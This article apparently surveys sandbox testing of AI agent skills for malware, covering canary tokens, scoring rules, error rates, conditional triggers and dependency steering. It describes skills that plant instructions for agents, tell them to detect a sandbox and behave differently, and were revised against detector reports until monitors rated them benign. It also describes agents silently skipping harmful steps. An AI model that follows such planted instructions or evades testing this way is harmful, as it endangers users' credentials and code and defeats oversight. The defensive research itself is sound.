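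Fake secrets are still needed alongside labels. A script that checks a key's format before stealing it may stop when it finds `#data1`, while a believable fake key would pass the check. SkillDetonate also attaches its labels when a program reads a file, so a key that exists only in an environment variable may never get one. One run with labels and another with ordinary canary tokens would cover both cases.

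A tester without SkillDetonate can do some of the tracking by hand. If the search for a token finds nothing, the tester can use the system-call record to see which programs opened the file containing it, which files those programs wrote afterwards, and whether they or any program that later read those files opened a connection. This is slow but practical for a single skill with a handful of tokens, and it works on encrypted data because it doesn't depend on the contents.

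## Turning the evidence into a verdict

After a run, the tester must decide whether to install the skill, using the logs, the transcript, the list of planted tokens and any scanner findings. Published systems decide in different ways. SkillDetonate marks a skill as malicious if it breaks the confidentiality rule or the integrity rule. Truong-Le and colleagues' system calculates a score from the sandbox record and leaves the final verdict to a language model. Both systems have published error rates, but these come from small tests.

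### Judging each suspicion separately

A skill can be suspicious for several reasons, and a single run may settle only some of them, so Zhao and colleagues test each scanner finding separately. For example, if the scanner reports that a skill may read a private SSH key and send it to an outside server, they put a fake key with a unique canary value in the usual place, then ask an agent to do an ordinary job with a private code repository.

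The verdict comes from fixed rules, not a model's opinion. The finding is "confirmed" if the agent reaches the suspicious step and the logs show the harm, such as the canary value in an outgoing request. It is "refuted" only if the agent reaches the step, the monitoring is complete and the harm doesn't follow. Anything else is "inconclusive", including a timeout, a gap in the logs or a refusal by the agent. Zhao and colleagues don't treat a failure to reproduce the harm as evidence that a skill is safe.

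Lan and Xiao (2026), in *Runtime Skill Audit*, handle refusals differently. Their system aims its tasks at the riskiest parts of a skill and runs them in OpenClaw. A language model then gives one of four verdicts: "benign executed", "harmful executed", "harmful blocked" or "uncertain". One test skill, `report-brief-sync`, was described as a tool for tidying report notes. The agent read the skill's helper script, found code for sending the agent's saved login to a remote server, and refused to run it. No data left the sandbox, but the system still labelled the skill malicious, with the verdict "harmful blocked".

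That seems right for `report-brief-sync`, because the tester can open the script and find the code the agent objected to. A refusal that doesn't lead to a specific instruction or piece of code is better treated as inconclusive, since models sometimes refuse harmless tasks.

### Observed actions and stated intentions

Truong-Le and colleagues' scoring method gives more weight to what a skill did in the sandbox than to what its text suggests it might do. Each suspicious pattern starts with 40, 70 or 100 points for low, medium or high severity. The method multiplies these points by a factor for evidence quality, then applies any upper or lower limit. The last column below shows the result for a high-severity pattern.

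| Evidence | Multiplier | Limit | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Talk of an attack that nothing specific in the skill supports | 0.45 | At most 25 | 25 |
| Weak supporting signs of intent, not observed in the run | 0.50 | At most 25 | 25 |
| An intention not carried out, with little support in the files | 0.55 | At most 30 | 30 |
| An intention traced to a specific command, path or piece of code in the skill | 0.70 | None | 70 |
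| A clearly dangerous step in the skill's files that the agent skipped | 0.85 | At least 85 | 85 |
| Behaviour observed in the run | 1.00 | None | 100 |
| Observed behaviour that several independent records support | 1.15 | None | 100, the maximum |

The low scores at the top prevent the system from treating the agent's own words as evidence against the skill. If the agent writes "I will not send these credentials anywhere", the transcript mentions sending credentials, but the skill may never have contained an instruction to send them. The same problem arises with a security guide that describes attacks to help prevent them. Truong-Le and colleagues therefore trace each statement back to the skill's files before giving it much weight.

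The system then combines the patterns into one score:

score = highest pattern score + 0.1 × (sum of the other pattern scores) + bonus

The bonus is 0, 5, 10 or 15 points, depending on how many independent groups of evidence support the result, and the total can't exceed 100. Suppose the agent skipped a clearly dangerous upload (85 points) and the skill's files also contain a medium-severity instruction (70 × 0.70 = 49 points). With a bonus of 5, the score is 85 + 4.9 + 5 = 94.9, above the threshold of 35 for a malicious result. Three unsupported mentions of an attack would score only 25 + 2.5 + 2.5 = 30.

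Truong-Le and colleagues describe the score as a heuristic, so a score of 94.9 doesn't mean a 95% chance that the skill is malicious. They didn't test how other multipliers or limits would change the results. The ranking of the evidence is more useful to a tester than the exact numbers.

### The `research-lookup` false alarm

The system classified the harmless skill `research-lookup` as malware, although the skill's sandbox evidence scored only 27.5, below the threshold. The system's report included a finding, with 100% confidence, that the run had produced no evidence of malware. But the language model that makes the final decision also receives the skill's files and the scanner's findings, and it gave the skill a final score of 92.

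The supposed data theft was a script that sent an API key to OpenRouter, a service that gives access to language models. The key was for OpenRouter, so the skill was logging in. If a tester had planted a canary token as the key, the logs would have shown the token going to OpenRouter, its only proper destination.

Truong-Le and colleagues accept that the installer line is part of the vendor's normal setup but still consider it a supply-chain risk. The line alone doesn't justify calling the skill malware.

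The system can pass a case to a person if three rounds of reasoning don't settle it. It didn't do this for any of the 140 test skills, including `research-lookup`, even though its findings about that skill contradicted each other. It is safer to send a skill to a person whenever the sandbox record and the reading of the files disagree, however confident the model is.

### How much a sandbox run adds

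Truong-Le and colleagues also measured how much each kind of evidence helps. They gave the same language-model system different evidence about the same 140 skills and compared the results using the F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged skills that are malicious) and recall (the detection rate):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 ranges from 0 to 1, and it is high only when both precision and recall are high.

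| Evidence given to the system | Malicious skills caught (of 80) | Harmless skills flagged (of 60) | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The skill's content | 54 | 21 | 0.70 |
| Content and scanner findings | 28 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Content and sandbox evidence | 63 | 5 | 0.85 |
| Content, scanner findings and sandbox evidence | 68 | 5 | 0.89 |

Sandbox evidence made the biggest difference. With it, the system caught nine more malicious skills and flagged 16 fewer harmless ones than it did using the content alone.

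Adding scanner findings to the sandbox evidence helped a little more. The system caught five more malicious skills, still caught all the earlier ones, and flagged the same five harmless ones. This is weaker evidence than the first comparison. If the scanner findings made no real difference and each change was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, all five would be gains about 1 time in 32.

### SkillDetonate's results

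Ji and colleagues tested SkillDetonate on SkillJect, a benchmark of artificial skills with instructions designed to manipulate an agent. They excluded the benchmark's social-engineering attacks as out of scope. The test used 150 malicious and 50 harmless skills, each in three forms: the original, a disguised version with altered text and code, and a packed version whose real instructions appear only at run time.

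SkillDetonate detected 96.7% of the malicious versions and flagged 2% of the harmless ones. It took an average of 153 seconds and about 14,100 model tokens per skill. At that rate, testing 1,000 skills one at a time would take about 43 hours and 14 million tokens.

Ji and colleagues had designed both disguises themselves, so they also tried VulMask, an independent method. Detection fell to 89.3% on the VulMask versions, which lowers the overall average to 94.8%.

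The researchers compared SkillDetonate with simply asking the same agent and model whether each skill was malicious. The simpler approach caught 56% of the malicious skills across all four forms. It also flagged 38% of the packed harmless skills, probably because a skill that unpacks its own instructions looks suspicious. SkillDetonate flagged none of these, because unpacking a file inside the skill's own folder breaks neither of its rules.

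Ji and colleagues then removed SkillDetonate's two main techniques, one at a time:

| Skills flagged | Full system | Without taint tracking | Without closure lift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious, original | 98.0% | 99.3% | 98.0% |
| Malicious, disguised | 96.7% | 92.0% | 96.0% |
| Malicious, packed | 95.3% | 96.0% | 30.0% |
| Malicious, all three forms | 96.7% | 95.8% | 74.7% |
| Harmless, all three forms | 2.0% | 16.0% | 0.7% |

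Taint tracking mainly prevents false alarms. Removing it barely changes detection but raises false alarms from 2% to 16%, because the system can no longer distinguish a skill that merely opens a sensitive file or contacts a server from one that sends the file's contents out. A tester who only watches for sensitive reads and network connections can therefore expect many false alarms.

Closure lift matters almost entirely for packed skills. Removing it barely affects detection of the other two forms.

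### How reliable the figures are

The 2% false-positive rate comes from 3 alarms in 150 runs: one on an original skill, two on disguised versions and none on packed versions. Because the three versions of each skill do the same job, the 150 runs provide less evidence than runs of 150 different skills would. For the original skills alone, the rate is 1 in 50, with a 95% confidence interval from under 0.1% to about 11%. The true rate could therefore be several times higher than 2%.

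Two other sandbox systems had more false alarms. Lan and Xiao's system flagged 4 of 50 harmless skills from OpenClaw's public collection (8%) and caught 44 of 50 malicious ones (88%). Truong-Le and colleagues' full system flagged 5 of 60 harmless skills (about 8%). These samples are small too, and the systems and skills differ, but a cautious tester could reasonably plan for a false alarm rate of 8%.

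A larger test would give a much more reliable false-positive rate for SkillDetonate, and it would be practical. Guo and colleagues' benchmark includes 4,000 of ClawHub's most downloaded skills as harmless examples. At 153 seconds each, SkillDetonate could run all of them in about a week.

SkillDetonate's detection rate was lower on real malicious skills, averaging 87.3% across the original, disguised and packed versions. Most of the misses happened because the agent read the harmful instruction but didn't carry it out.

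This 87.3% detection rate covers 622 of the 703 real skills and leaves out the 81 that the team couldn't reproduce in its sandbox. Detection across all 703 would be between about 77% (0.873 × 622 / 703), if SkillDetonate missed all 81, and about 89%, if it caught them all. The exclusions therefore don't make 87.3% a lower bound, although Ji and colleagues say they do. For a user with only a Linux sandbox, the lower end of the range is more realistic, since a payload that can't run there leaves less to detect.

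Because most of the real skills use a fake prerequisite, the 87.3% figure mainly measures how well SkillDetonate detects that attack. SkillDetonate may do better or worse on real skills that steal credentials or change an agent's memory.

SkillDetonate caught 87.6% of the undisguised real skills, while Cisco's scanner caught 98.6%. A clean sandbox run therefore shouldn't override a specific scanner finding, such as a file that antivirus engines recognise as a password stealer.

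### What a flag means when most skills are harmless

When malicious skills are rare, most of a sandbox's flags can be wrong, as with scanners. Suppose a system tests 1,000 skills and flags 87% of the malicious ones and 2% of the harmless ones. The table compares the results when 1% of the skills are malicious, similar to ESET's March count, and when 12% are, as in Koi Security's audit of ClawHub during the ClawHavoc campaign.

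| Result | 10 malicious skills in 1,000 | 120 malicious skills in 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious skills caught | About 9 | About 104 |
| Malicious skills passed | About 1 | About 16 |
| Harmless skills flagged | About 20 | About 18 |
| Share of flags that are correct | About 30% | About 86% |
| Share of passed skills that are malicious | About 0.1% | About 1.8% |

False alarms outnumber the malicious skills when only 10 skills are malicious. With 120 malicious skills, most flags are correct, but 16 of those skills go unflagged.

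The same calculation works for a single skill if the tester can estimate the odds that it is malicious before the test:

odds after the test = odds before × (chance of the result if malicious / chance of the result if harmless)

For a flag, the fraction is 0.87 / 0.02, or about 43. For a pass, it is 0.13 / 0.98, or about 1/7.5. A flag therefore changes the odds much more than a pass does. If a skill has a 1 in 100 chance of being malicious, a flag raises that chance to about 30%, while a pass lowers it to about 0.13%.

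These numbers are only illustrative, because the 87% detection rate comes from real malicious skills, most of them part of a few campaigns, while the 2% false-positive rate comes from harmless benchmark skills. Nobody has shown that SkillDetonate achieves both rates on the same set of real skills. If the false-positive rate were 8% and 10 in 1,000 skills were malicious, there would be about 79 false alarms, and only about one flag in ten would be correct. If the detection rate were 77%, about 28 of 120 malicious skills would pass instead of 16.

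F1 scores also depend on the share of skills that are malicious. Truong-Le and colleagues' F1 of 0.89 comes from a test in which more than half of the skills were malicious. If 1% were malicious, the same error rates would give an F1 of about 0.17.

A scanner's results can change a lot outside a benchmark. Zhao and colleagues tested their scanner on a benchmark where half the skills were malicious, and 80.2% of its flags were correct. They then scanned 66,157 ClawHub skills, and the scanner flagged 2,473. After sandbox tests and manual review, they confirmed 627 of those as malicious, or about one in four. Some of the others may also be malicious, since failing to confirm an attack in a sandbox doesn't prove that a skill is safe.

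The scanner's false-positive rate changed too. It flagged about 24% of the harmless benchmark skills, but its unconfirmed flags on ClawHub were only about 3% of the remaining skills. At the benchmark rate, it would have raised more than 15,000 false alarms there.

A single detection rate is a poor guide unless the tester knows which attacks the test included. In Guo and colleagues' tests, VirusTotal detected 21.6% of the malicious skills in the full benchmark but 87.9% of the real ones. Most of the real skills delivered malware, and VirusTotal detected 99.3% of these. It detected only 9.1% of the real skills that stole credentials.

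Someone choosing one skill can be stricter than a registry because false alarms matter less to an individual. A person who wrongly rejects a skill can usually find another or do the task without it. A registry with 67,000 skills would get over 1,300 false alarms at a rate of 2%, and each could block a legitimate author's work.

### Rules for a decision

The rules below are for someone testing a single skill. They follow from the evidence above, but nobody has measured how often they give the wrong verdict when used together.

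| Decision | When it applies | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reject | The logs or files show a specific harmful act or instruction that the skill's job doesn't explain | `invoice-tidy` sends the project's settings to an unknown server |
| Human review | The behaviour could be legitimate, or the evidence conflicts | `research-lookup` runs a vendor's installer |
| Rerun | The test didn't reach the suspicious step, or the recording was incomplete | The agent stops because a program is missing |
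| Provisional approval | The planned tasks worked, the logs are complete and nothing remains unexplained | A slide-editing skill changes only the test slides |

One confirmed harmful act is enough to reject a skill, even if ten other runs were clean. The clearest case is a canary token sent to an address unrelated to the task, when the same task without the skill doesn't send it there. Other grounds for rejection are fetching an unknown program from an unrelated address and making an unexplained change to a startup entry, the agent's settings or its memory files. An unsuccessful attack also counts, so a skill fails if the agent refused to run a script that would steal a login and the tester can find the code responsible.

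More runs also make a false alarm more likely, so the tester should investigate each alert before rejecting the skill. This means tracing the alert to an instruction or script and checking it against the run without the skill.

A human reviewer mainly has to decide whether the advertised task requires sending this data to this destination. `research-lookup` sends the key to the service that issued it, which is fine, but the reviewer would still need to read the installer script and check that it comes from the vendor. A backup skill needs a closer look, because even on a familiar storage service, the account receiving the data could belong to an attacker. If the reviewer can't find a good explanation for the transfer, the safest choice is not to install the skill.

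Reruns need a limit. Lan and Xiao's system diagnoses a failed run, repairs the setup and tries again within a fixed budget. For example, it can add a missing file, allow more time or provide a fake version of an app the skill expects. Three repaired attempts is a reasonable limit for one person. If the suspicious step still hasn't run, the skill should go to human review with that finding marked inconclusive, rather than being approved because the tester ran out of time.

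Before provisional approval, the tester should have explained every serious scanner finding or refuted it with a run that reached the flagged step. The tester should also have checked the agent's answers for false information, which may leave no trace in the logs. The approval covers only the files with the recorded hashes, used with the agent, permissions and kinds of task in the test. It is provisional because testing can miss malicious skills. SkillDetonate missed about one in eight of the real malicious skills it ran.

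## When malicious behaviour does not appear in the test

A clean run shows that a skill did nothing suspicious with a particular agent, task and environment over a few minutes. This is weak evidence of safety, because the agent may have ignored the harmful part of the skill, or the sandbox may have lacked something the attack needed. Better monitoring doesn't help in either case, because there is no malicious behaviour to record.

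### Why SkillDetonate missed real malicious skills

Ji and colleagues investigated each of SkillDetonate's misses on real malicious skills. In most cases, the agent read the malicious instruction but didn't carry it out. It skipped a step, such as fetching and running a program, or decided that a step's condition wasn't met.

Other skills needed a server, key or account that the sandbox didn't have. The few remaining misses ran past the 900-second limit.

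Ji and colleagues say that none of these causes is a flaw in SkillDetonate's design, because it reliably judges whatever the agent does. That is a fair defence of the monitoring, but the user is still told that a malicious skill is "safe". "Inconclusive" would be a better verdict when the transcript shows that the agent read a risky instruction but did not follow it. A tester could also catch some of the missing-server cases by checking the network log for failed downloads.

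How the agent encounters an instruction may also affect whether the agent follows it. SkillDetonate caught 87.6% of the 622 real skills in their original form and 90.5% in packed form, a difference of about 18 skills, although packing doesn't change the payload. The difference may come from closure lift, which gives newly unpacked instructions directly to the agent, or from chance variation between runs.

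### How a cautious agent can hide a dangerous skill

Suppose a skill includes a step that uploads the user's keys. A tester runs it in a sandbox with a cautious agent, which skips that step without reporting it. The logs show no upload, so the tester approves the skill for a whole team. A colleague then uses it with a less cautious agent, which uploads the keys. The first agent's caution prevented no harm, because the sandbox held nothing that needed protecting, and it hid the danger from the tester and the team.

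Even a small change to the test agent's instructions can keep malicious behaviour from appearing. *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code on 139 combinations of a task and a skill containing a harmful instruction. The agent attempted the harmful action in 50 of them. That number fell to 37 with a general security policy in the agent's prompt and to 32 with a more targeted one. A tester who added the targeted policy would have seen over a third fewer harmful attempts.

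The size of the effect is hard to predict. *Skill-Inject* (2026) found that a security warning made Sonnet 4.5 less likely to follow harmful instructions in skills but made little difference to GPT-5.1-Max. In *Poisoned Skills* (2026), which used no warning, the same planted skill file succeeded 13.7% of the time with the most resistant of seven models and 68.9% with the least resistant. The file was meant to make models answer requests they would normally refuse, so these rates may not apply to malware.

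A model's settings can also affect the result. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tested attacks on agents that control robot arms. GPT-6 Astra reached an unsafe result in 72% of cases at low reasoning effort and 94% at high effort. Attacks that hide instructions in emails and other material are closer to a malicious skill, and their success rate varied less, from 82% to 91% across the five model settings tested. A tester should still record the settings along with the model's name.

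An open refusal is much more useful than silence because it points to the instruction the agent objected to. *SkillHarm* (Ning, 2026), a benchmark of malicious skills, therefore counts explicit refusals separately and also reports how often attacks succeed once the agent has engaged with the harmful file. In Truong-Le and colleagues' constrained run, the agent reports the steps it skips, which also recovers some of the evidence a cautious agent would otherwise hide.

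### Instructions that a task never reaches

A single task rarely tests all of a skill's instructions. In *Skill Coverage*, Tan, Huang and Sun (2026) measured how much of a skill's text agents use. They rewrote the instructions as statements that pair a condition with an action, such as "when adding calculated values to a spreadsheet, use Excel formulas". A run covers this statement only if the agent adds calculated values. Whether the agent then uses formulas doesn't matter, because the run has tested the instruction either way.

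On SkillsBench, a benchmark of ordinary tasks, five combinations of agent and model covered an average of 39% to 46% of a skill's statements. A language model judged the coverage and agreed with human reviewers on 89% of a sample. The benchmark's tasks measure how useful skills are, so a tester who writes tasks to reach specific instructions should cover more. An agent can still complete a realistic task and leave more than half of a skill untested.

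Agents also skip instructions for reasons unrelated to safety. Tan and colleagues took tasks that agents had failed, emphasised the instructions the agents hadn't followed, and ran each task three more times. On average, this recovered 16% of the failed tasks. Some of the gain may come from the extra attempts, but the result suggests that agents had overlooked some instructions. An agent in a sandbox could overlook a malicious instruction in the same way.

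A tester can make a similar list by hand, with one line for each instruction and its condition, and mark which ones each run reached. The list won't cover everything the agent might do. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 followed the instructions in a sample of 40 skills. At most about 3% of its commands matched the text of SKILL.md exactly, and roughly a third were of a kind absent from the file's code examples. An agent that improvises this much may carry out an instruction harmlessly in one run and still cause harm when it follows the same instruction in the next.

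### Triggers

A trigger is a condition that must be met before an attack runs. *Do Not Mention This to the User*, by Liu and colleagues, reports undocumented features in 115 of its 157 confirmed malicious skills, and 18.4% of those features were conditional triggers. One skill, *Stealth Ops*, downloads a second payload only if it has administrator rights, the machine's name suggests a production server, and the time is outside working hours. A typical sandbox with an ordinary user account and a random machine name would not meet the first two conditions, so the payload would not download at any hour.

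| What the trigger depends on | Example | How a tester can look for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date or time | *Stealth Ops* waiting until after hours | Change the sandbox's clock and repeat the run |
| User or machine | *Stealth Ops* checking for administrator rights and a production server | Give the sandbox a believable name, files and role |
| Operating system | A fake prerequisite that runs only on a Mac | Repeat the run on that system |
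| Request | An instruction that applies only to invoices | Write a task that meets the condition |
| Earlier session | A skill that changes its own files in one task and does harm in the next | Keep the changed files and run a second task |
| Outside signal | Two skills in Liu and colleagues' collection that wait for a codeword | Read the files, since a test is unlikely to include the word |

Some of these checks conflict with good isolation. An ordinary user account protects the sandbox, but an attack that waits for administrator rights will not run under it. A run with those rights needs full isolation from the host, because malicious software may try to break out and damage the analyst's computer, as Wang and colleagues warn. A large change to the clock can also make harmless skills fail, because encrypted connections depend on certificates with expiry dates.

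Testers usually start every run on a clean machine, but attacks that span two sessions require an exception. Of the 879 samples in SkillHarm, 192 (22%) do their harm only in a second task, after the first has altered the skill. Ning carries the altered skill into a new environment for the second task. A tester can do the same, then return to a clean machine for the next skill. The 22% reflects a choice made in building the benchmark and is not an estimate of how common such attacks are.

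Nobody knows how many skills in public registries contain triggers that haven't fired yet. Liu and colleagues ran each suspicious skill three to five times with different inputs, with a limit of 60 seconds. Two researchers then reviewed 413 of the 4,130 skills that the tests hadn't confirmed as malicious. They classed 93.2% of these as dormant malware and another 1.9% as attacks that needed more than one session.

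The 93.2% is hard to accept. If it held for all 4,130 skills, about 3,850 would be malicious but dormant, almost 25 times the number confirmed. The reviewers were judging skills whose suspected attacks nobody had seen run, and static patterns like those used to select the skills also match many harmless tools. An appendix to the same paper gives the number of dormant threats as unknown, which is the safer conclusion. Even so, the 60-second limit is too short for a test meant to catch delayed attacks.

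### Skills that recognise a test

Some ordinary malware looks for signs of an analysis environment and hides its payload if it finds them. A script in a skill can do the same. Ji and colleagues point out that a skill's text can also ask the agent to work out whether it is in a sandbox and act accordingly. The text could also persuade the agent to stop, postpone or clean up the harmful steps during a test. They describe these as possible attacks and don't cite a registry skill that uses them.

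An instruction telling the agent to check whether it is in a test may be easier to find than a check buried in code. A skill for summarising documents has no obvious reason to include such an instruction, so a reviewer who finds one in SKILL.md has good reason to be suspicious. The agent's transcript may also show it considering whether it is in a test. Reading SKILL.md and the transcript doesn't help if the check is in a script, or if a server outside the sandbox selects what to send.

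Malware researchers have long compared a program's behaviour in different environments. In 2011, Lindorfer, Kolbitsch and Comparetti described a way to detect malware that changes its behaviour depending on its environment. BareCloud, a 2014 system, used physical machines to find programs that behave differently in simulated ones. If a program acts only where it detects no sign of analysis, that precaution is itself a reason to suspect it.

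The same idea can work for skills, but the results are harder to interpret because an agent's behaviour varies between runs even in the same environment. If a skill contacts an unknown server in four of five runs on a realistic machine and in none of five in a bare container, the difference is worth investigating. If it does so in only one of the five realistic runs and none of the container runs, the difference could easily be due to chance.

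### What Cohen's theorem rules out

No test can catch every malicious program. Fred Cohen proved a version of this for viruses in a 1987 paper. Suppose a detector always gave the right answer. An attacker could write a program that runs the detector on itself, spreads if the answer is "harmless" and does nothing if the answer is "virus". Either answer would be wrong, so a perfect detector can't exist.

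Ji and colleagues cite this result to explain why no sandbox is guaranteed to reveal everything an attacker has hidden behind a condition. The limit applies to skills because they can contain any program, and it will also apply to future sandboxes and better models.

The theorem rules out a detector that is right about every possible program. It doesn't imply that typical malicious skills are hard to detect, and it can't be used to estimate what share a good test will miss. A tester can avoid missing attacks by accepting more false alarms, in the extreme case by rejecting every skill, and can answer "inconclusive" when the evidence is poor. The misses that Ji and colleagues analysed had ordinary causes, such as an agent that ignored an instruction or a server that was offline, and a better test could prevent many of them.

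### How much repeated runs help

If a payload fires with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs all miss it is:

P(miss) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a payload has a 30% chance of appearing in each run, the chance that it appears in none of five runs is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. That chance falls to 5.8% with eight runs and 4.0% with nine, so a tester needs nine runs for 95% confidence. At SkillDetonate's average of 153 seconds per run, nine runs take about 23 minutes.

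| Payload fires in | Chance that five runs miss it | Runs needed for 95% confidence | Time at 153 seconds each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% of runs | 3% | 5 | 13 minutes |
| 30% of runs | 17% | 9 | 23 minutes |
| 10% of runs | 59% | 29 | 1 hour 14 minutes |
| 5% of runs | 77% | 59 | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| No runs | 100% | No number is enough | No limit |

A payload that rarely fires is still dangerous because the user will probably run the skill far more often than the tester did. If the payload fires in 5% of runs, nine test runs have a 63% chance of missing it. Someone who then uses the skill 100 times under the same conditions has a 99% chance of setting it off at least once.

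Repetition adds nothing if the payload can't fire in the sandbox at all. Suppose a share q of malicious skills is in this position, while the rest fire with probability p. The chance of missing a malicious skill becomes:

P(miss) = q + (1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ

If 10% of malicious skills never misbehave in the sandbox, and each of the others has a 30% chance of misbehaving in each run, one run misses 73% of malicious skills and nine runs miss about 14%. A thousand runs would still miss the 10% that never misbehave there. These values are only illustrative, since nobody has measured that share for real skills.

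Varying the runs is therefore better than repeating the same one. Suppose a payload fires in 30% of runs with one of three models and never with the other two, and the tester doesn't know which model is vulnerable. Choosing one model at random for all nine runs gives a 68% chance of missing the payload. Three runs with each model reduce this to 0.7³, or about 34%. If the payload fires equally often with all three models, both plans are equally likely to detect it. The same reasoning applies to varying tasks and environments.

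### Changing the conditions of the test

Using several agent models, including an obedient one, addresses the most common cause of SkillDetonate's misses. But the models may share a weakness, such as missing a step near the end of a long file, so three models can be less varied than they seem.

Varied tasks are most useful when the tester bases them on the skill's own conditions, as SkillSentry does, because random variations of the same request may all follow the same path. Ji and colleagues also suggest rewording the request that starts the test, which could help if the agent follows an instruction only under some wordings.

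Simulated services can stand in for many of the missing servers, keys and accounts. A realistic environment helps set off triggers that depend on the user or machine, and makes the sandbox harder for a skill to recognise. Such an environment takes the most work to build, and the tester has to guess which details a skill will check.

Ji and colleagues would like researchers to develop a standard test environment for skills, with fake services, canary credentials and reproducible images. They compare it to the shared sandboxes used in malware research, such as Cuckoo. A standard environment would make results easier to compare and save each tester from building one. It would also give attackers a single environment to study, so its names, files and accounts should change from run to run.

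These remedies are reasonable, but Ji and colleagues didn't measure how many of their missed skills each one would have caught.

### An agent that follows every branch

Ji and colleagues' most ambitious proposal is a "force-execution agent", a model trained to carry out every instruction in a skill, including those whose conditions aren't met. They haven't built or tested one. The idea comes from forced execution in malware analysis, where a system such as X-Force (2014) makes a program run code paths that would normally need a missing input or a different environment.

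Such an agent would remove the paradox of the cautious tester, because it wouldn't decline a step or decide that a condition was false. It could also ignore an instruction to behave differently in a sandbox. It might also need only a few runs. If a skill has ten independent yes-or-no conditions, two runs can reach each branch once, with every condition treated as true in one run and false in the other. Testing all 1,024 combinations would take almost two days at 153 seconds each. Attacks that need a particular mixture of true and false conditions would require more than two runs.

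A tester who followed every instruction in the text still wouldn't reach every branch in a bundled script. They would need forced execution to run the remaining branches, and neither method can show what an outside server would have sent under different conditions.

Forced execution could also cause false alarms. A legitimate skill for managing databases might include an instruction to delete a database after the user confirms. An agent that treats every condition as true would delete it without asking, and the log would look like an attack. A tester should treat the result as a reason to investigate, then repeat the run with an ordinary agent after actually meeting the condition. If the agent deletes the database only when the user has confirmed, the skill is working as described.

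## When the harm looks like ordinary work

A skill can pass a sandbox test even when the monitor records the harmful action, because the action looks like ordinary work. For example, a coding skill might lead the agent to use a package that an attacker controls. The agent writes an unfamiliar package name into a program, as coding agents often do, which triggers no canary token and breaks no rule about forbidden actions. The same problem arises when a skill gives biased advice or emails the wrong person.

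### Steering an agent towards a package

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register one of those names and wait for someone to install it. *Trust Me, Import This* shows that a skill can make a model recommend a package the attacker chose in advance, which the paper calls dependency steering. The skill keeps its original purpose, but extra text presents the package as the proper choice.

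The researchers gave five open models harmless Python coding tasks. The usual target was `awesome_request`, an invented alternative to `requests`, a popular package for contacting web services. They compared a skill that simply recommended the target with one whose wording they had optimised over several rounds. An attack succeeded if the target appeared in the answer's imports, installation commands or list of required packages.

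| Model | Simple recommendation, generated requests | Optimised wording, generated requests | Optimised wording, questions from Stack Overflow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7% | 79% | 39% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12% | 35% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 67% | 90% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 61% | 94% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 88% | 100% | 62% |

Within the Qwen family, the largest model was the easiest to steer with the optimised wording, so a more capable model isn't necessarily safer. Judging by the exact percentages, some tests probably used only about 30 requests, so these rates are rough. None of the five models is a commercial agent, and the researchers measured whether a model named the package, not whether anyone installed it.

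### What the defences detected

The researchers then submitted one set of optimised skills for each model to eight security tools. Each tool gave the same result for all five models.

| Type of defence | Tool | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules and code analysis | Cisco Skill Scanner | Missed |
| Rules and code analysis | SkillRisk | Missed |
| Rules and code analysis | SkillCheck from Repello AI | Flagged as low risk |
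| Language model or agent | Snyk Agent Red Teaming | Detected |
| Language model or agent | Cisco Skill Scanner with GPT-4.1 | Missed |
| Language model or agent | SkillCheck from Mondoo | Missed |
| Language model or agent | SkillProbe | Missed |
| Sandbox | SandyClaw | Detected |

SandyClaw, the commercial sandbox from Permiso Security (now part of the identity-security company Okta), runs a skill with a live agent. According to Permiso's *Introducing SandyClaw*, the user uploads the skill, picks a model and writes a test request. SandyClaw records the model's actions, file reads and writes, attempts to access credentials, and decrypted network traffic. Four detection engines and Permiso's own rules then check the record. In this experiment, GPT-4.1 also analysed the record.

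It is unclear how much running the skills contributed to SandyClaw's success. Cisco's scanner used the same model without running the skills and missed them all, so the record of the run may have helped. But the two tools have different rules and may prompt the model differently. The researchers optimised these skills only to succeed, with no reward for looking innocent. They report no results for harmless skills, and a tool that flagged everything would have done just as well.

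The researchers next used the tools' reports to revise a skill aimed at Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Snyk's tool no longer found any problems, and SandyClaw lowered its verdict from "malicious" to "suspicious" and rated the run itself benign. The revised skill still got the target package into 66% of answers, down from 90%.

The benign rating was arguably correct about what happened in the sandbox, because the researchers used only harmless packages. If the agent wrote the import into a file, SandyClaw would have recorded it, but a rule against unfamiliar imports would flag many legitimate coding skills. Network rules don't solve the problem either, since programmers download packages all the time. *AgentSpy* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's actions against security rules. The system adds a package registry to the permitted addresses when a task needs one, so a download of the attacker's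 package from that registry would look like any other download.

Permiso rates SandyClaw's resistance to evasion as high because a skill's behaviour is observable. In dependency steering, the behaviour is easy to observe but hard to recognise as harmful. Testing with a request about spreadsheets would also fail to reveal a skill that steers only code for contacting web services. This matters for Permiso's searchable database of past verdicts, because a verdict there may be based on someone else's request.

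### Biased advice, worse work and misused access

A skill that gives biased advice may take no suspicious action for a sandbox to record. `money-radar`, one of the skills that Unit 42 found on ClawHub, directed users to products that earned its publisher a commission. In Lan and Xiao's system, a skill gets the verdict "benign executed" if the agent completes the task "without security-relevant side effects". A skill that gives financial advice favouring its publisher could get that verdict.

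A skill can also make the agent's work worse without adding anything false. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes a skill whose last step was to commit and document the work. The agent stopped after that step. Without the skill, it went on to run checks that mattered for passing the task's tests. Nothing suggests that the skill's author meant harm, but a malicious author could write the same ending, and the sandbox would record only that the agent had finished early.

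Harmful code can also look like an honest mistake. *PhantomSkill* (Lin and Yu, 2026) tested malicious scripts written to resemble ordinary programming errors. A coding agent using GPT-5.5 raised concerns about these scripts in 11% of trials, compared with 25% for openly malicious ones.

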